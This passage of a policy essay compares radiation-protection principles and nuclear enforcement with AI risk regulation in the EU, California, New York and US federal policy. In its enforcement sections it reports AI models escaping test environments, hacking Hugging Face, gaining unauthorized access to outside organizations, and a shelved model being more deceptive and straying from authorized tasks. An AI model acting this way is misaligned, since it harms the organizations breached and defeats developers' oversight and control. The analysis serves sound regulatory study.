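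Dose limits fit the *ex ante* view better than the *ex post* view. If a practice gave a million people 1 mSv each, about 50 of them would die of cancer. On the *ex post* view, each of those 50 would have a full complaint, and the practice could go ahead only if every alternative gave someone an equally strong complaint. A dose limit instead restricts each person's risk before the outcome is known. But the *ex ante* view doesn't support any fixed number. Whether a neighbor can reasonably object to 1 mSv a year depends on what the neighbor gains and what the alternatives are, so the limit is at best a convenient approximation.

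### The four premises applied to an AI catastrophe

These philosophers were mostly thinking about vaccines, vehicles and power stations, so what their views imply for AI is an inference.

Premise 1, that an activity must do more good than harm, still holds, but it protects people poorly when benefits are unequal. Suppose an AI system adds a one in 100,000 annual chance of killing everyone, which is ICRP's constraint for a member of the public. If a life is worth $13 million, this risk costs each person $130 a year. Three billion people use the system and gain $500 each, while the other 5.2 billion gain nothing.

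| Group | Benefit per year | Cost of the risk per year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion users | $1.5 trillion | $390 billion | Gain of $1.11 trillion |
| 5.2 billion others | None | $676 billion | Loss of $676 billion |
| Everyone | $1.5 trillion | $1.07 trillion | Gain of $434 billion |

The system passes a net-benefit test and stays within the individual limit, but it makes most of humanity worse off. It fails Hansson's condition because it exposes those 5.2 billion people to risk without benefiting them.

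The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a similar case. Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants none of the benefits of modern life, lives under a flight path and is killed by debris from an airplane. One answer to his complaint is that everybody, including Jeb, gains from a general freedom to live as they choose, even if some ways of life impose small risks on others. That answer is reasonable for air travel but much less convincing for a technology that could end every way of life at once, particularly if a few companies chose to build it.

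The users in the example could compensate everyone else and still be better off, but they would have to pay beforehand, since nobody could pay or receive anything after extinction. For catastrophes that people survive, victims would also need compensation afterwards. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that *ex ante* contractualism cannot explain why victims of a risky practice are owed anything once the harm occurs, which is another reason not to rely on that view alone.

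Premise 2, the duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonable, carries over most easily. It doesn't depend on consent or on who benefits, and it is hard to see how a developer could reasonably object to a cheap and effective safeguard.

In radiation protection, the individual limit (premise 3) keeps a few people from bearing a heavy burden for the benefit of the rest. It would do the same for AI disasters with identifiable victims, such as patients in a hospital that a cyberattack shuts down. Its purpose would change for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because no majority would survive to benefit, although some people would have enjoyed more of the benefits beforehand.

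Individual limits do not account for how many people share a risk. Similarly, contractualists who refuse to add up different people's complaints have trouble explaining why extinction is worse than a single death. The number of deaths counts only in an assessment of total welfare. Much of the case for a strict limit on extinction risk therefore rests on the same concern for total welfare that limits are supposed to restrain.

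The *ex post* view has a different problem. In the vaccine case, the children's outcomes are independent of each other, so it is practically certain that some will die. A single worldwide catastrophe almost certainly won't happen in any one year, so it will probably have no victims that year. If an objection requires a practically certain victim, the *ex post* view would therefore allow a gamble with every life on Earth, but if a possible victim is enough, it would forbid almost everything.

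The strength of a person's complaint may also depend on what the probability represents. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that a complaint should be discounted if the harm is objectively unlikely, but not if it only seems unlikely because we lack information. A trained AI model may already contain a flaw that will cause a disaster under conditions certain to occur. A developer's estimate of a one in 100,000 chance of disaster would then reflect only the developer's ignorance, and a person exposed to the model could reasonably refuse to have their complaint discounted on that basis.

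Premise 4, which permits risk without individual consent, is the weakest of the four when applied to AI. Someone who has never used a chatbot faces the same risk of extinction as the chief executive of an AI company, and neither can avoid it. Users may have accepted a company's terms, but they had no authority to accept them for everyone else. But requiring unanimous consent would let any one of 8.2 billion people block a technology that might cure someone else's fatal disease, and the patient would have a serious objection to that.

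The obvious substitute is a public decision, and Dobney and colleagues want the people at risk to take part in such decisions. ICRP cites the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public rights to information and participation in environmental decisions. But a parliament represents only its own citizens, and an AI catastrophe could kill people in countries that had no vote.

People also have reasons to want information even if they can't act on it. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia's cases, city officials must remove hazardous waste. They can warn the public, knowing that some people will ignore the warnings and suffer lung damage, or they can work in secret, which would injure fewer people. Most contractualists favor the warnings, because secrecy treats adults as unable to manage their own lives. A developer that runs a dangerous model internally without telling anyone is open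 to the same objection. Publishing the risk would answer part of the objection, but it would not give people a way to avoid the danger, whereas the city's residents could stay indoors until it had passed.

For AI, then, premise 4 needs at least two further conditions. Everyone at risk should receive either a fair share of the benefits or compensation in advance, and institutions that represent them should have approved the risk. No existing arrangement meets both conditions.

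### People who may never exist

The ICRP recommends that future people receive at least as much protection as people alive today. This rule makes sense for nuclear waste, because a person born 500 years from now could drink water it contaminated and would have grounds for complaint. Contractualists can accept such complaints because they ask what people could reasonably reject, which doesn't require an actual bargain between generations.

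Extinction is different because it would leave no future people to complain. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a related problem with the example of a woman who can have a healthy child in summer or a different, less healthy child in winter. If she has the winter child, that child has no complaint, because it would otherwise never have existed, and the summer child doesn't exist to complain. Her choice still seems wrong. Parfit concluded that people should be able to reject a principle for impartial reasons, such as concern for the well-being of whoever will live, as well as for personal ones. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), stays closer to Scanlon's view and argues that extinction would wrong people alive at the time, through early death or distress, but not people who never come to exist.

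An individual limit protects only people who exist at some time, so it can't support the judgment that the loss of all future generations is the worst part of extinction. That judgment has to rest on premise 1, with the loss counted as part of the total harm. A regulator could also reject the judgment and still have strong reasons to prevent the deaths of 8.2 billion living people.

### Whether medical exposure is a better comparison

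Patients are exempt from dose limits because the person at risk is usually also the person who benefits. Supporters of rapid AI development could argue that humanity is in the same position. If AI might cure cancer, everyone at risk is also a potential patient, and a fixed limit could do more harm than good.

The comparison shows that a fixed limit can be too strict when the same people bear the risk and gain from it. But the balance of risk and benefit can differ from person to person. In the United States, a 70-year-old has roughly a 2% chance of dying within a year and a 20-year-old about 0.1%. Suppose treatments developed with AI halved both figures, but AI also added a 0.1% annual risk of extinction. The older person's risk would fall to about 1.1%, while the younger person's would rise to about 0.15%. The 20-year-old might gain later in life if the treatments lasted, but would first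 have to survive decades of extra risk.

The comparison between medical scans and AI deployment fails on consent. A patient can refuse a scan, and one patient's scan doesn't expose the rest of the town. The doctor also has a duty to that patient, whereas an AI developer has no such relationship with most of the people it puts at risk.

Medical research is a closer match, because volunteers take risks partly for the benefit of others and nobody knows the results in advance. The IAEA considers radiation exposure in medical research justified only if it complies with the Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's code for research on people, and is subject to the advice of an ethics committee. The declaration generally requires each participant's informed consent. A hospital could not enroll a whole town in a trial just because the town would probably be healthier on average.

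## Enforcement of the three principles

National regulators enforce the three principles. ICRP and the IAEA cannot penalize a company that ignores the principles. ICRP only gives advice, and the IAEA reviews a country's radiation safety only if the country invites it. An unfavorable review carries no penalty. The IAEA's better-known inspections, which can lead to a referral to the UN Security Council, check whether governments are diverting nuclear material to weapons. National regulators find dose limits much easier to enforce than optimization or justification.

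### Licenses, dosimeters and reports

In the United States, a company needs a license before it can operate a reactor or possess more than small quantities of most radioactive materials. It has to show the NRC, or a state regulator with delegated powers, that its equipment, staff and procedures are adequate. Its written commitments usually become conditions of the license. Because the license covers possession, a company needs one even for research or storage.

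Workers likely to receive more than a tenth of the annual limit must wear dosimeters, which accredited laboratories generally process. According to the NRC's *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024*, 166 license holders monitored 90,579 people that year. Fewer than half received a measurable dose, and those who did averaged 1.6 mSv. More than 22,000 people appeared in the records of at least two license holders, so the agency combines the records to find each person's total dose.

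The operator must also report when something goes wrong. The table gives the main deadlines under the American rules, from eCFR's *Subpart M—Reports* (2026).

| Event | Deadline for the operator |
|---|---|
| Someone may have received 25 rem (250 mSv) or more | Immediately |
| Someone may have received more than 5 rem (50 mSv) within 24 hours | Within 24 hours of discovery |
| A dose exceeded a legal limit, or releases into the air exceeded the constraint | Written report within 30 days |
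| Routine doses of monitored workers | Every year by April 30 |

In the written report, the operator must estimate each person's dose, explain the cause and describe how it will prevent a recurrence. An overexposed worker must receive their own dose data no later than the NRC does.

The NRC also stations inspectors at operating nuclear power plants. It can fine a license holder, order changes, or suspend or revoke the license. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and the plant did not restart until 1989.

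### A breach of the dose limit in Indiana

On April 8, 2025, two workers at a plant in Noblesville, Indiana, owned by the radioactive drug maker Curium, removed a container of radioactive waste from its shielding and stayed in the area for 20 minutes. Radiation levels exceeded 1,000 roentgens an hour, but the workers' meter was reliable only up to 10. Their dosimeter alarms were set at 0.1 roentgens an hour. The whole work area had exceeded that level before they started, so the alarms could not warn them that the danger had increased.

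The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2025) puts the workers' doses for the year up to that day at 138 and 99 mSv. The annual limit is 50 mSv. One of them also received a skin dose nearly five times the limit. The agency proposed a fine of $72,000, the standard amount for violations of this severity. It gave Curium credit for correcting the problems but not for finding them, because the accident had revealed them.

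To prove that Curium had breached the limit, the NRC only had to compare a dose with that limit. It didn't have to decide what better shielding would have cost or whether the work was worthwhile. The fine was small, though. At the $5,200 per person-rem that the agency uses to value avoided doses, avoiding the two workers' whole-body doses would have been worth about $123,000. A company that depends on radioactive material has more reason to fear losing its license than being fined.

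### A failure of optimization in Missouri

The NRC also cited Curium for breaking the ALARA rule, but a case from the Callaway nuclear power plant in Missouri is a clearer example because nobody there exceeded a limit. Managers expected workers to receive a collective dose of 165 person-rem during a refueling shutdown in late 1999, but the workers received 305.

NRC's *Final Significance Determination for Three White Findings and Notice of Violation* (2001) attributed a significant part of the difference to poor planning. The plant scheduled maintenance near pipes soon after chemical cleaning had temporarily raised the radiation around them. Workers serviced the steam generators before anyone had flushed the drains, and without filling one side with water to shield themselves. Contractors had too little practice on mock-ups, so they took longer than necessary.

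The operator and the NRC then disagreed about what counted as a single "job". Under the NRC's method at the time, a job counted as a "white" finding, the second-lowest of four grades, if it exceeded 25 person-rem and went more than 50% over its estimate. Several smaller overruns could also add up to a white finding. The operator's definition would have produced one white finding, while the NRC's produced three. The NRC prevailed, issued a notice of violation and placed the plant in a category that receives closer oversight, but its letter imposed no fine.

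At a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, the extra 140 person-rem implies about 0.07 expected deaths, compared with about 0.012 from the Curium workers' doses. Even if poor planning caused only half of the excess, the expected harm from Callaway's failure was roughly three times that from Curium's. The harm was harder to prove because the NRC had to show what the dose would have been with reasonable planning. It used the operator's estimate as a starting point, but NRC guidance did not require such estimates to be accurate, so an operator could make a violation less likely by estimating high.

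The NRC has since made this kind of failure almost irrelevant to a reactor's safety grade. Its *Occupational Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* (2026), the inspection manual in force since August 3, no longer includes ALARA. A finding that involves no overexposure is now always "green", the lowest grade, even if a worker avoided an overexposure only by luck. Callaway's planning would get a green at most, while a reactor worker's dose of 138 mSv would get a "yellow", two grades higher. The regulation will require ALARA until the agency completes its proposal to abolish the requirement, but inspectors have already lost much of their means of enforcing it.

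British courts can punish a failure of optimization more directly. HSM's *Workers faced decade of exposure to radiation risk* reports that Terrill Bros, a foundry in Cornwall, was fined £33,750 for relying on rules and procedures to keep people out of a radiography enclosure instead of the industry-standard door with interlocks. HSE's *Company fined after worker exposed to radiation* reports that Mistras, an inspection company, was fined £26,000 after pleading guilty in May 2025 to breaching both the dose-limit rule and the duty to restrict exposure. Fines also depend on a company's size and conduct, so two cases don't establish a pattern. But the Terrill case suggests that optimization is easier to enforce when an inspector can point to a standard precaution that the operator left out.

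Inspectors have even less to check for justification, because the government decides whether a practice is justified before it begins. No one checks each year whether a reactor has produced the promised benefits. Authorities can stop an activity that was never approved or is banned, but they rarely reconsider an approved practice.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act comes closest to enforcing a limit on frontier AI. It requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are those large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the law still applies to it.

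Under the code, a developer sets criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable. It normally divides the risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. It may proceed with development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must improve the safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model, then reassess the risks.

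This is a limit, but each developer sets its own, as if a nuclear power station could choose its own dose limit unless the regulator objected. The code requires enough safeguards to make the risk acceptable, but it has no clear equivalent of the duty in radiation protection to keep reducing risk below that level.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce risks. In serious cases it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

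The Commission prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues". It reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Limited resources may be part of the reason. The evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, while the NRC had roughly 2,800 employees in 2024.

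Formal enforcement nevertheless began quickly. The AI Office sent its first official requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of models that pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11, a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalling models, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

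The first difficult case concerns models that escaped during testing. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The account relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which describes the inquiry as an investigation of both companies.

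Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If the exemption covers the escapes, the EU can regulate the sale of a dangerous model but not the earlier experiment, even if that is where the model first harms someone. The Commission might answer that the duty to manage systemic risk covers a model's whole life, as assumed in the code. This dispute mostly does not arise in radiation law, which requires a license for possession.

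A recall also can't reach the copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 1, 2026. Its main duties cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk and how the company decides whether its safeguards are adequate.

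The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. This turns a voluntary risk threshold into something like a legal limit, although the company can still change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. A company that removed a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, would have to follow only the weaker version.

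New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have set a limit enforceable by someone other than the developer, by prohibiting a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments of early 2026 replaced the prohibition with duties close to California's. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York added a dedicated office within its financial regulator, and it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

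Neither law requires a developer to show that a model does more good than harm or to adopt every reasonable safeguard, and neither gives an official the power to refuse a release. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue. The NRC's fines are also small, but the NRC can revoke a license.

### The federal framework and the withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 a presidential executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could examine leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's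 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

The government thus stopped a deployment for 19 days, which no other AI regime discussed here is known to have done. But it is hard to tell which principle it was enforcing. Export controls protect national security and foreign policy interests and contain no general test of a model's benefits, safeguards or risk to the public. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. In its letter to Curium, by contrast, the NRC identified each rule the company broke, explained how the company broke it and described how to contest the penalty.

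| Regime in December 2026 | Closest radiation principle | Who can stop a deployment | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Limit, chosen by the developer | The AI Office can request withdrawal or recall | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Limit, chosen by the developer | Only the developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Limit, chosen by the developer | Only the developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
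| US federal framework | Unclear | The Commerce Department, through export controls | None for the voluntary part; fines or prison for breaking export controls |

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies can also withhold their own models. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, as Reuters reported on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorized.

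This is good evidence that an internal limit can restrain a company even when competitors are moving fast. OpenAI also gave up less than it would have by abandoning its plans, because a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Outsiders don't know how far the first model fell short, or whether OpenAI would have made the same decision if no replacement had been close. A nuclear operator also usually shuts down its own reactor before a regulator has to intervene, but unlike OpenAI, it knows that the regulator can shut the reactor down if it doesn't.

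### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. METR decides what to publish, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions.

METR published its first results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August Risk Report, the basis for the company's latest judgment that its benefits justified its risks, had understated this acceleration.

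METR probably could not have established this without access. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's interpretation. On November 10, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. METR could not have ordered Anthropic to reconsider a deployment or pay a fine.

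OpenAI described a similar arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Bank examiners and the NRC's resident inspectors work for agencies that the companies they inspect cannot dismiss. An AI company can presumably let an agreement expire if it dislikes the results. The attention this would attract provides some protection, but less than a legal right of entry would.

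### What AI enforcement lacks

AI has nothing like the dose records that 166 license holders sent to the NRC for 2024. Developers publish test results when they release a model, and each company chooses most of its own tests. There is no agreed unit of risk, but regulators could start with simpler counts. A developer might report every quarter how often its agents left their permitted environment, how many attacks got past its filters, and how long any safeguard was switched off. These counts wouldn't add up to a total risk, but they would at least reveal trends, and a company that had to compile them might sooner notice incidents such as the hacks by Anthropic's models.

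Incident reporting is further along but has many gaps. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Under the EU code, developers have two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the type of harm.

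In California, an AI system that escapes its developer's control generally counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, or if it deceives its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. A hack that injures nobody might not qualify. American radiation rules require a report as soon as a dose passes a limit, long before any cancer could appear. Neither of the overexposed Curium workers reported immediate effects, but the NRC could still investigate, and other operators could learn from the published account. California will publish only an anonymized annual summary of incidents, beginning in 2027.

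The largest gap is the lack of a power to refuse a model before its release. A radiation regulator can withhold a license until an applicant proves that its plans are adequate, so missing evidence counts against the applicant. The AI Office normally has to identify a problem in a model that is already in use. That may be enough for harms that appear gradually, but it isn't enough for a catastrophe. Neither a recall nor a fine of 3% of turnover could undo the damage, and a company that expected to be ruined anyway would have little reason to fear the fine.

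Critics of licensing can cite the events of June 2026 to argue that an official with the power to refuse a model might do so on the basis of a test that no developer has seen. This risk is a stronger reason to require published criteria, written reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal than to leave the decision with developers, since the government has already shown that it can block a model without any of those protections. Nuclear applicants in the United States largely have them.
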